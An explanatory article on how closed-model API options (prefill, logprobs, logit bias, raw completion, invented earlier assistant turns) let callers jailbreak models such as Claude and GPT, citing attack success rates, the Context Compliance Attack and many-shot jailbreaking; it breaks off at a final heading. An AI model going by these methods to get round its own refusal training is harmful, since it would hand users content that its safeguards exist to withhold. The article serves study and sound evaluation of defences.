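# How API features of closed AI models enable attacks that normally need the weights

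## What a closed API withholds and what four request options give back

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its weights, which its developer sets by training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. Others, such as Anthropic with its Claude models and OpenAI with most of its GPT models, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends a request containing text, and the server sends text back. This prevents attacks that require inspecting the model's internals or interfering with its computation.

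Four API request options also give the caller part of the control that access to the weights would provide. Depending on the provider and the model, the caller can write the first words of the reply (prefill), read the probabilities of the most likely next words (logprobs), raise or lower the chances of chosen words (logit bias), or send text without chat formatting (a raw completion endpoint). Developers offered these options for ordinary purposes, such as getting output in a fixed format or measuring a model's confidence in a classification. Researchers have also used them to build jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

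### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, split the computation into two stages. Nearly all of the model goes into turning the text into a list of numbers (a few thousand, in the open models they cite), the hidden state. A final matrix then turns the hidden state into logits, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

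pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and n is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose a user asks for something the model was trained to refuse, and the first token of the reply can only be "Sorry", "Sure" or "Step" (as in "Step 1").

| First token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Logprob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorry | 4 | 54.60 | 0.936 | −0.066 |
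| Sure | 1 | 2.72 | 0.047 | −3.066 |
| Step | 0 | 1.00 | 0.017 | −4.066 |

The last column holds the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability. A logprob of zero means certainty, and a lower logprob means a less likely token. On this log scale, softmax subtracts the same number from every logit (4.066 here), so "Sorry" and "Sure" are 3 apart in both columns. In a real example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o mini classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. The label "Art" got a logprob of −0.028 (97.2%), and "Sports" got −4.278 (1.4%).

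The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that ends the reply. Before the softmax step, the software divides all logits by an adjustable number called the temperature. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat API, gives a range of 0 to 2. At temperature 2, the example's logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. "Sorry" is still the most likely opening, but about a quarter of the draws now produce a different token.

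The text contains no record of where each token came from. If the reply starts with "Sure", the model computes the second token the same way whether the model sampled "Sure" itself (about a 1 in 21 chance at the normal temperature) or someone else put it there.

### The chat template

A chat model reads a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models, explains how a chat template joins a list of messages into one text. Each message is labelled with a role, such as system, user or assistant, and special marker tokens separate the messages. Different models use different markers, and a model given the wrong ones performs much worse.

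OpenAI (2025) published the template of its open-weight gpt-oss models under the name harmony. When a user asks "What is 2 + 2?", the model reads a marker that opens the message, the word "user", a marker that ends the header, the question, a marker that closes the message, and then another opening marker and the word "assistant". The model continues the text from there. Hugging Face warns that without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, a model may continue writing the user's message.

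The caller supplies the instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's earlier turns in this text. The provider's software adds the markers and opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes what follows, so in an ordinary request the caller does not write the first token of the reply. Prefill lets the caller write the start of the reply, and a raw completion endpoint lets the caller lay out the whole text.

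The markers may strengthen refusals as well as separate the speakers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when the tokens of the assistant header were inserted into the middle of a reply, harmful and harmless text were much easier to tell apart from the model's hidden states there than from those at the last word it had generated. This finding gives some reason to expect weaker refusals when the template is missing, but it doesn't test how the model responds to raw text.

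### Why refusal sits in the first few tokens

Control over the opening of a reply matters because safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, each in a base version (before safety training) and an aligned version (after it). On 330 harmful instructions, the aligned Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

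With no forced opening, the Llama base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Although the base models had never learned to refuse, they had learned how a sentence with that beginning usually continues. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a refusal phrase likely at the start of a reply, while barely changing the rest of the model.

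To check whether training does take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions position by position using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The pᵢ are the aligned model's probabilities for the next token and the qᵢ are the base model's. If a base model gave "Sorry", "Sure" and "Step" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the divergence for the example above would be about 1.29. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. Qi and colleagues fed both models the same harmful answers and computed the divergence at each token. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, which means that once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts its continuation much as the base model would.

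They attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals do not write replies that start to comply and then stop. Reinforcement learning, the other common method, scores replies that the model generates, so a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings it would need to recover from.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason from the mathematics of training. The closer the model's prediction already is to the target, the less training changes the weights. With the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the target token, the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p. If the base model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the gradient there is 0.95, while for a later word with a probability of 0.95 it is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues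 prove a more general result. Where the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities with respect to the weights stays below C·√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. Their measurements on two Llama base models fit this only loosely. The probability of the next token climbs steeply after the first positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but they count values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, and at 0.5 the bound no longer guarantees a small gradient.

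It is less certain how far the finding applies to Claude and current GPT models. The KL measurement needs a model's full probabilities before and after safety training, which outsiders cannot get for a closed model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as the known condition of current models, but it relies on Qi and colleagues for this claim. The depth of alignment also depends on how a model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, on three models, replacing standard preference training with a staged version raised average suppression of unsafe text at token positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. Recovery training targets the same weakness by teaching a model to turn back from a bad beginning. The finding is also harder to apply to models that reason before they answer, because their first output tokens belong to the reasoning, not the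 visible reply.

### What the weights allow and what an API gives back

A person who holds the weights controls every step of generation. They can begin the reply with any text, read all the logits at each step, change them before a token is sampled, and leave out the chat template. They can also read the hidden states (activations) and compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the probability of a chosen output. With gradients, they can search systematically for jailbreaks by finding the token swaps most likely to help.

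*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from software testing for levels of access. Black-box access lets a user send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. The paper defines grey-box access by what a user can see. For attacks, it makes sense to count what a user can set as well, since a logit bias changes the computation partway through even though it reveals nothing by itself.

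| With the weights | API option that partly restores it | What the caller still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Begin the reply | Prefill | Any say over models that do not accept it |
| Read all logits | Logprobs | All but the likeliest tokens |
| Change any logit at any step | Logit bias | A different bias for each step of one reply |
| Drop the chat template | Raw completion endpoint | Access to newer models |
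| Compute gradients | None | Everything |
| Read activations | None | Everything |

The options are narrower than the abilities beside them, and not every model supports them. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* describes prefilling, where the model continues its reply from the point where the caller's assistant message stops. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support this, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from a maker of software for AI agents. OpenAI's chat API returns logprobs for at most 20 tokens per position and accepts logit biases between −100 and 100, with support varying by model. OpenAI's *Create completion* lists three models for its raw-text endpoint: GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002.

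None of the four options returns gradients or activations directly. Attackers have instead used logprobs to guide a trial-and-error search, and Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of one layer of some OpenAI models by combining logprobs with logit bias. Both methods take many requests to approximate something that a holder of the weights can read or compute directly.

### How researchers measure an attack's success

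Most results on these attacks are attack success rates, meaning the share of test requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge counts as compliant. Qi and colleagues, for instance, used their 330 instructions as the requests and GPT-4 as the judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of this rate can come from the test rather than the attack.

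The judge makes mistakes in both directions. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, the expected reported rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models on which an attack truly works half the time. A judge with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model reports 46%. On the second, with 0.90 and 0.30, it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. This has happened with Claude: Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that both of their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer, an error they rarely saw with other models.

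The choice of requests matters as much. Chu and colleagues assembled 160 supposedly forbidden requests, but the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. One request asked how the subscription model of adult websites works, which providers' rules don't forbid under any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

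More attempts also raise the chance of success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% for p = 0.01 and K = 392. Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their method, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for a gradient-based attack on the same Llama 2 model, but they used the best of 392 responses per request for their method and only one for the gradient-based attack. In the three-token example, 50 draws at the normal temperature give a 96% chance of at least one reply that does not open with "Sorry".

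Repeating a plain request can rival an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu's requests unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2, and the model complied at least once for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in Chu's comparison had reached 88%, under a similar but not identical judge. An attack's best result out of many tries therefore needs to be compared with the same number of plain retries.

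## Prefill: starting the model's reply for it

Prefill requires the least work from the caller of the four options. An ordinary chat request ends with a message from the user. A prefilled request adds a message with the assistant role, containing the words the caller wants the reply to start with. In 2024, researchers used prefill in an attack that they counted as successful on every Claude model they tested.

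### A prefilled request step by step

LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide to a library that gives many companies' models a common interface, gives a harmless example. The user message asks who won the World Cup in 2022, and the assistant message that follows contains only the word "Argentina". The provider's software runs both messages through the chat template, which writes the question between its markers, then the header of an assistant turn, then "Argentina". The software leaves out the marker that would close the turn after a finished reply, so the text ends partway through the assistant's turn. The model then computes probabilities for the token after "Argentina" and might continue with "won the 2022 World Cup".

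Hugging Face's library has separate settings for starting a new assistant message and continuing the last one. The first adds the tokens that start an assistant message, and the second removes the end-of-sequence tokens from the last message so that the model continues it. Using both returns an error, because the same text cannot continue an old message and also start a new one. Some services require the caller to mark a prefill with an extra field in the message. With Anthropic's API, placing the assistant message last was enough.

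Callers usually prefill to get output that another program can read. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks Claude to extract the name, size, price and colour from a product description as JSON (a text format that puts data between braces). Without a prefill, Claude writes an introductory sentence, then the JSON, then the same details as a list. A program that accepts only pure JSON would fail on the first word. If the caller prefills an opening brace, Claude skips the introduction, because the next token is likely to begin the name of the first field and very unlikely to be "Here's". Claude then returns the rest of the JSON object, and the caller's program puts the brace back in front.

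Prefill can also affect more than the format. Anthropic's guide describes a role-play in which Claude has been Sherlock Holmes for fifty turns, then breaks character and begins a reply with "As an AI assistant". Claude stays in character when the prefill is the detective's name in brackets and the instructions set up the role.

The guide lists two restrictions. A prefill that ends in a space causes an error, probably because tokens usually include the space before a word, so text ending in a bare space is unusual input for the model. Prefill also did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons in writing before it replies. Hugging Face describes the underlying conflict for open models, where prefilling the visible reply closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot reason first.

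### Why an agreeable opening gets past refusal

Newer models also begin refusals with stock phrases, as Qi and colleagues found for Llama 2 and Gemma. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined how two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, answered questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. For Llama, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers, which most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). For Qwen, "I" and "As" (from "As a language model") did the same. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses this pattern for a defence. Its software first generates a few tokens, taking the most likely one each time. These are usually enough to detect a refusal before the software allows any riskier sampling.

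The chance that a model complies can therefore be split by the first token t:

P(comply) = Σₜ P(t) · P(comply | t)

In the earlier example, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Step" had probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Suppose the model goes on to comply 1% of the time after "Sorry", 80% after "Sure" and 90% after "Step". Without a prefill, the overall chance that it complies is 0.936 × 0.01 + 0.047 × 0.80 + 0.017 × 0.90, or about 6%. If the caller prefills "Sure", the chance rises to 80%, with the same request and the same weights. The caller now chooses the first token, so the first factor, P(t), no longer matters, and safety training that works mainly by making "Sorry" likely has no effect on what follows.

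Qi and colleagues tested such an attack by prefilling the first k tokens of a harmful answer and measuring how the attack success rate changed with k. The second factor, P(comply | t), can still be below 1, because a model can write or receive an agreeable first sentence and then refuse in the next. How often models do this varies a great deal, and so do the results of prefill attacks.

### Services that continue the message and services that close it

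An API can accept a final assistant message without continuing it. The software may close that message with the usual marker and open a new assistant turn after it. The model then treats "Argentina" as an earlier reply and writes a new one from its first token, where a refusal normally appears. Other services reject the request. Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, tried prefill in 2026 on models served through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service and got an error because the last turn had to come from the user.

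OpenAI's chat API closes a final assistant message before the model replies. The clearest technical evidence is code in OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models* (2023) that counts the tokens in a request. The code treats every message as complete, with a marker at each end, and adds three tokens because every reply begins with a new assistant header. Its count matched the API's figure of 129 tokens on all four models in the example. But the example conversation ended with a user message, so the match does not show what happens after a final assistant message.

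In the forum thread *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a developer describes sending GPT-4o an assistant message containing only "<", hoping that the model would continue with code. Instead, the model began its reply with another "<". Another user explained that the API adds an unseen assistant prompt and cannot continue text that the caller supplies.

In the thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, an OpenAI engineer wrote that the company had no plans to allow prefill because "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Sanders also wrote, in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, that OpenAI disables prefilling for safety, although customers like the control that prefilling gives them.

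Some older OpenAI models nevertheless behaved as if they supported prefill. A user in *Restarting partially completed chat completion API calls* found that the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 continued an unfinished text from where it stopped, while later versions started over. An answer in *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* calls such continuation a matter of chance. Given a conversation with an unfinished reply, these models predicted that the next turn would complete it. They still generated the first token of that turn, so they could have started a refusal with "Sorry" instead.

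Researchers can easily mistake this behaviour for prefill, because the API gives no warning. In an example from *OpenAI Compatible API Implementation Variance*, OpenAI's API returns an ordinary reply to a GPT-4.1 request that ends with an assistant message. Testers have to check how the reply begins to find out whether a service continues the message. The difference is easy to see if the message they supply ends with half a word or an unclosed brace.

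### The attack on Claude in 2024

The best-known results come from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They used 50 requests that other researchers had selected from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, to avoid near-duplicates. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. With prefill, the attack succeeded on all 50 requests against Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has since released several generations of models, so the figures are dated, but this remains the fullest published test of prefill on Claude.

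Prefill was only one part of the attack. The researchers also wrote a long prompt template with rules for the reply's format, including a fixed opening and a numbered outline for the model to fill in. They put some of the rules in the system prompt, the part of a request that holds general instructions, and the rest in the user message. The prefill supplied the opening that the template required. They also repeated each request, up to 100 times for some results, and counted the request as a success if any reply scored 10. The paper calls these repetitions restarts.

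Claude 2.1 needed all 100 tries, and its result is the least reliable because each try gives the judge another chance to mistake a safe reply for a harmful one. The safe replies that the judges got wrong copied the template's outline without filling in the blanks, so that a step contained little more than "Start from here to do so". If the judge wrongly accepts 3% of safe replies, the chance of at least one false success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, so a model that never gave a harmful answer could score almost as high as Claude 2.1 did.

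Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a reply can correctly receive the top score, 10, without containing anything an attacker could use.

The researchers also tested an attack on Claude that does not use prefill. On GPT-4, they had searched for strings of tokens that make an agreeable answer more likely when added to the end of a request. This search needs logprobs, which Claude's API did not return, so they reused the GPT-4 strings, together with the template and repeated tries. The attack scored 0% on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2.1, but 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 98% on Claude 3 Haiku and 100% on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 2.0. If Anthropic had not offered prefill, this attack would therefore have failed on Claude 3 Opus but still worked on most of the other models.

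### What prefill added to the template

The paper's appendix reports results for the attack with and without the prefill, and with the prefill but without the template, so the effects of the prefill and the template can be separated. The first three columns of figures below are for a single try, and the last is for the best of ten tries, all with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Template only | Prefill only | Both | Both, best of 10 |
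| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 72% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

Prefill accounted for almost all of the attack's success on the three Claude 3 models. The template alone failed on Haiku and Opus, and adding the prefill raised the success rate on a single try to 96% for Haiku and 76% for Opus. (A second table in the appendix gives 100% for the same test on Haiku.) On Claude 2.0, the template already worked 92% of the time, and adding the prefill did not improve it.

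On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the template and the prefill reinforced each other. If they had worked independently, with success rates of 48% and 36% respectively, at least one would have succeeded on about 67% of requests. Together they succeeded on all 50. The split of the first-token formula may explain this. The prefill fixes the opening, and the template describes in advance what should follow, which makes the model more likely to continue than to switch to a refusal.

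The success rate also depended on where the template's rules were placed. With the entire template in the user message and no prefill, it was 6% on Claude 2.0. Splitting the rules between the system prompt and the user message raised it to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same change raised it from 14% to 48%.

The figures for prefill alone deserve more caution than those for the full attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the replies with both GPT-4 and a simpler rule-based judge, and the results sometimes differed widely. With prefill alone and ten tries on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 counted 98% of requests as successes and the rule-based judge counted 32%. With a single try of the full attack on Claude 2.1, GPT-4 counted 14% and the rule-based judge 68%. For the full attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two scores were close, at 100% and 98%, so that result is much less likely to depend on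 the choice of judge.

### Fixed and rewritten prefills

A year later, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, tested prefill on six models with all 520 AdvBench requests. Their first variant, static prefilling, put the same short agreeable phrase in front of every reply. The second, optimised prefilling, used another language model to improve the phrase. This attacker model A reads the request q, the current prefill pᵢ and the target model's last reply rᵢ, and writes a new prefill:

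pᵢ₊₁ = A(q, pᵢ, rᵢ)

The target model answers the request again with the new prefill, and a judge model decides whether the answer is harmful. The loop ends at the first harmful answer or after a set number of rounds. The attack uses only ordinary API requests, without logprobs or gradients.

Li and colleagues also combined both variants with ReNeLLM, an existing jailbreak that rewords a request and places it inside an invented scenario. The table gives the success rates, as judged by a language model.

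| Model | Fixed prefill | Optimised prefill | ReNeLLM | ReNeLLM + fixed | ReNeLLM + optimised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 90.8% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 87.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
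| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 72.7% | 76.9% |

On the DeepSeek and Gemini models, a fixed phrase worked on roughly a third to a little over half of the requests, and optimisation raised this to 85% or more. Better wording probably accounts for some of the gain. The rest may come from the extra tries, since each round is another chance for the target model to comply and for the judge to make a mistake. Li and colleagues don't compare the optimisation loop with the same number of repeats of a fixed phrase, which would show how much of the gain comes from wording and how much from extra tries.

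The 91% for GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that the model complied when a request ended with an agreeable assistant message, but it doesn't show what the model would have done with a true prefill. Li and colleagues list it among the models with confirmed support for prefill, but OpenAI's chat API starts a new turn after an assistant message, and older versions of the model tended to continue the text but did not always do so. The model was also an easy target, since Andriushchenko and colleagues had already reached 100% on it with their template alone.

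Both variants succeeded much less often on Claude than on the other models. Li and colleagues saw that Claude's replies often stopped after a few words when the prefill was optimised. They suspect that a separate filter cuts off the output when it detects harmful content. If they are right, the low success rates on Claude are partly due to the filter, and the model might have continued more often without it.

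Prefill was far more useful against Claude when combined with ReNeLLM. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ReNeLLM alone succeeded on 37.7% of requests and the fixed prefill alone on 12.1%. If the two attacks succeeded independently, at least one would work on about 45% of requests, but the combination reached 72.7%. In 2024, too, the prefill and the template worked much better together than either did alone.

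The two papers still disagree about how well prefill alone works on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and colleagues got 36% on a single try, three times the 12.1% of Li and colleagues. Several differences in the experiments could explain this:

- Li and colleagues used one phrase for all requests, while the prefill in the earlier paper restated what the request asked for.
- They tested the version of the model from October 2024, which may be newer than the one in the earlier paper.
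- They used all of AdvBench and a different judge.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributes.

### What several different openings add

Small changes in a prefill's wording can matter a lot, at least on small open models. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared three prefills on the first 100 AdvBench requests. The first was the standard agreeable sentence, the second added a colon and a line break to it, and the third turned the sentence into a title. Without any attack, all three models tested refused more than 93% of the requests.

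On Qwen3-8B, the standard sentence succeeded 61% of the time. The version with the colon and line break succeeded 98% of the time, and at least one of the three prefills worked on 99% of requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best single prefill reached 75% or 77% (the paper gives both numbers), and the three together reached 90% because different prefills worked on different requests. On Gemma-7B, the three together reached only 22%, one point more than the version with the line break. Even when one prefill succeeds almost as often as all three combined, as on Qwen, trying all three helps because the attacker doesn't need to know beforehand which one works best.

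For each attack, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran every request once and always took the most likely token. Repeating the same prefill would have produced much the same reply, so more tries alone do not explain these gains.

The paper also found that Gemma often resisted by writing the agreeable sentence and then refusing in the next one, even when the resulting text made little sense. In terms of the formula, its chance of complying after an agreeable opening was low. None of the three models naturally began replies with "Sure", even to harmless questions, and the paper suggests that a prefill closer to a model's own style may work better. A developer who tests a model only with the standard sentence can therefore overestimate its resistance, as the results for Qwen show.

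### Why TrendAI's rates are so much lower

In a 2026 test for TrendAI, Do reported far lower rates for newer commercial models. The test used 14 variants in four groups: plain agreeable openings, conversations with invented earlier turns, instructions to override or repeat text, and openings that impose a format such as JSON or a numbered list. The goal was to make the model write malicious code or reveal its system prompt. Each model received 420 requests. The article mentions 11 models from four providers, but its results list ten.

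| Model | Served through | Successes out of 420 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Own servers | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Own servers | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-instruct | Own servers | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% |
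| Claude 4.6 Opus | Google Vertex AI | Rejected | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | Rejected | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | Rejected | 0% |

Much of the gap comes from how successes are counted. Do's rate is the number of successes divided by all attempts, so it averages over strong and weak variants. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of up to 100 tries worked, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis if any of three prefills did. Do's 420 attempts fit 30 prompts with 14 variants each, although the article says 30 for each of the two goals, which would make 840. If that reading is right, the 66 successes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could come from as few as five prompts or from all 30. Counting a prompt as a success if any of its 14 variants worked would then give a rate between 17% and 100%.

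An attacker needs only one success for each request, so the average success rate per attempt understates the risk. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 15.7% would give a 91% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts (1 − (1 − 0.157)¹⁴). For Claude 4 Sonnet, a rate of 8.3% would give a 70% chance. The real figures are probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier prompts and a few variants accounted for most of them.

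The tasks also differ. AdvBench consists of requests that models learn to refuse, whereas a system prompt is often harmless text that the operator wants to keep private. One success the article shows is a one-line script that opens an alert box in a web browser, a standard teaching example that a model might well have given without any attack. The article reports no success rates for the same prompts without a prefill, so the test cannot show how much the prefill contributed. It also does not isolate prefill from other techniques, since the conversations with invented earlier turns produced most of the successes.

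How a provider serves a model can matter more than the model itself. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran Llama-3.1-8B themselves, three simple prefills succeeded 90% of the time. Here the success rate is 0%, because Bedrock rejected every request before it reached the model. The rate for Claude 4.6 Opus is also 0%, because Anthropic had removed prefill from that generation and the requests were rejected.

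The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini may not involve prefill at all. Do's test counts a prefill as accepted when the service returns no error, but OpenAI's own API also returns no error when it closes the prefilled message and starts a new turn. One of the article's examples suggests that Azure does the same. The injected text opened a JSON object and the value of its first field, so a true continuation would have filled in that value. GPT-4o's reply instead began with a new opening brace and a different field name. The 1.4% and 0.5% therefore most likely show how the two models respond to an odd earlier message while still generating their own first token.

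## Invented earlier turns and edited reasoning

Most chat APIs keep no memory between requests, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the caller's program sends the whole conversation again, including the assistant's earlier replies. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) attributes this stateless design to scalability, since the provider doesn't have to store every conversation.

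The caller can also change the conversation history. Suppose a user asks the model to name a cat and it suggests "Miso". In the next request, the caller can replace "Miso" with "Waffles" and ask why the model chose that name. The model treats "Waffles" as its own earlier reply and will probably explain why it suits a cat. The caller can just as easily invent the whole exchange.

A ban on prefill doesn't stop callers from inventing earlier assistant turns. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude models that reject prefill return an error if the conversation doesn't end with a user message. A conversation with an invented assistant reply followed by a new user message meets that requirement.

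### Precedent without a fixed first token

After an invented history, the model still generates the first token of its reply, so it can still refuse. The history only changes how likely each opening is. In the running example, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Step" had logits of 4, 1 and 0. Suppose a history of helpful answers lowers the logit of "Sorry" to 0. The probability of "Sorry" then falls from 94% to 21%, and that of "Sure" rises to 58%. If the model's chance of complying after each opening stays the same, its overall chance of complying rises from about 6% to 65%.

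Prefilling "Sure" succeeded 80% of the time, but five independent attempts with a 65% success rate each would succeed at least once 99.5% of the time. An invented history can also contain complete answers, so, unlike a short prefill, it may make the model more likely to continue after an agreeable opening.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on harmless preferences. They collected questions on which a model consistently chose the same option, such as independent games over blockbusters, and inserted text that argued for the other option. The text was either roughly the first 25 words of the reply (a prefill) or a complete earlier reply (an invented turn), which was followed by a request for one final answer. Claude Opus 4.5 both returned to its usual choice and claimed the inserted text as its own in 12% of cases after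 a prefill and 28% after an invented turn. This fits the idea that an earlier turn constrains the model less than a prefill does. However, asking for a final answer also invites the model to reconsider, and none of the questions called for a refusal.

### From a hundred invented answers to one

In 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker puts many invented exchanges between a user and an assistant before the real request. These exchanges can override safety training, according to the summary of the result by Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* The attack relies on language models' ordinary ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the text and continue it.

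Abhinav Pola tried a version of this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. When 100 invented turns were sent in the API's user and assistant roles, the model refused 1.5% of the questions. When the turns were sent as plain text with the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:", it refused every question. The chat template probably explains the difference, because it marks messages sent in the assistant role as the model's own replies, while typed labels are part of the user's text.

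This was an informal experiment on one model and one set of questions. Pola gave no refusal rate for the questions on their own, so it is unclear how far refusals fell. Multiple-choice answers are short and uniform, which makes the pattern easy to continue. The same number of examples might be less effective for a request that needs pages of instructions. Pola suggested that Anthropic withdraw prefill, but that alone would not stop an attack whose last message comes from the user.

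A single invented turn can be enough. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's article, describes the Context Compliance Attack. The caller writes an assistant reply that briefly discusses a topic and ends with a yes-or-no question offering to go further, then accepts the offer in the next message. In a harmless version, the invented reply mentions sourdough bread and asks whether the user would like a full recipe, and the user says yes. The last message contains almost nothing for a filter to flag, and a refusal would contradict the offer the model appears to have made.

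Russinovich and Salem tested 11 tasks, tried each one up to five times per model and checked the outputs by hand. They counted a task as completed if any attempt worked, though most successes came on the first attempt. GPT-4.5 completed nine tasks, o3-mini eight and o1 six. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed most of the tasks, and the two Llama 2 models completed none.

The test doesn't include the same requests without the invented turn, so it can't show how much the turn added. Some of the tasks were mild, such as a profane rant about inflation or a story in which one man cuts another in a fight, and some models may write these when asked directly. The invented turn is more likely to explain the successes on tasks such as drug synthesis and ransomware, which models are trained to refuse.

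### Whether models detect an altered history

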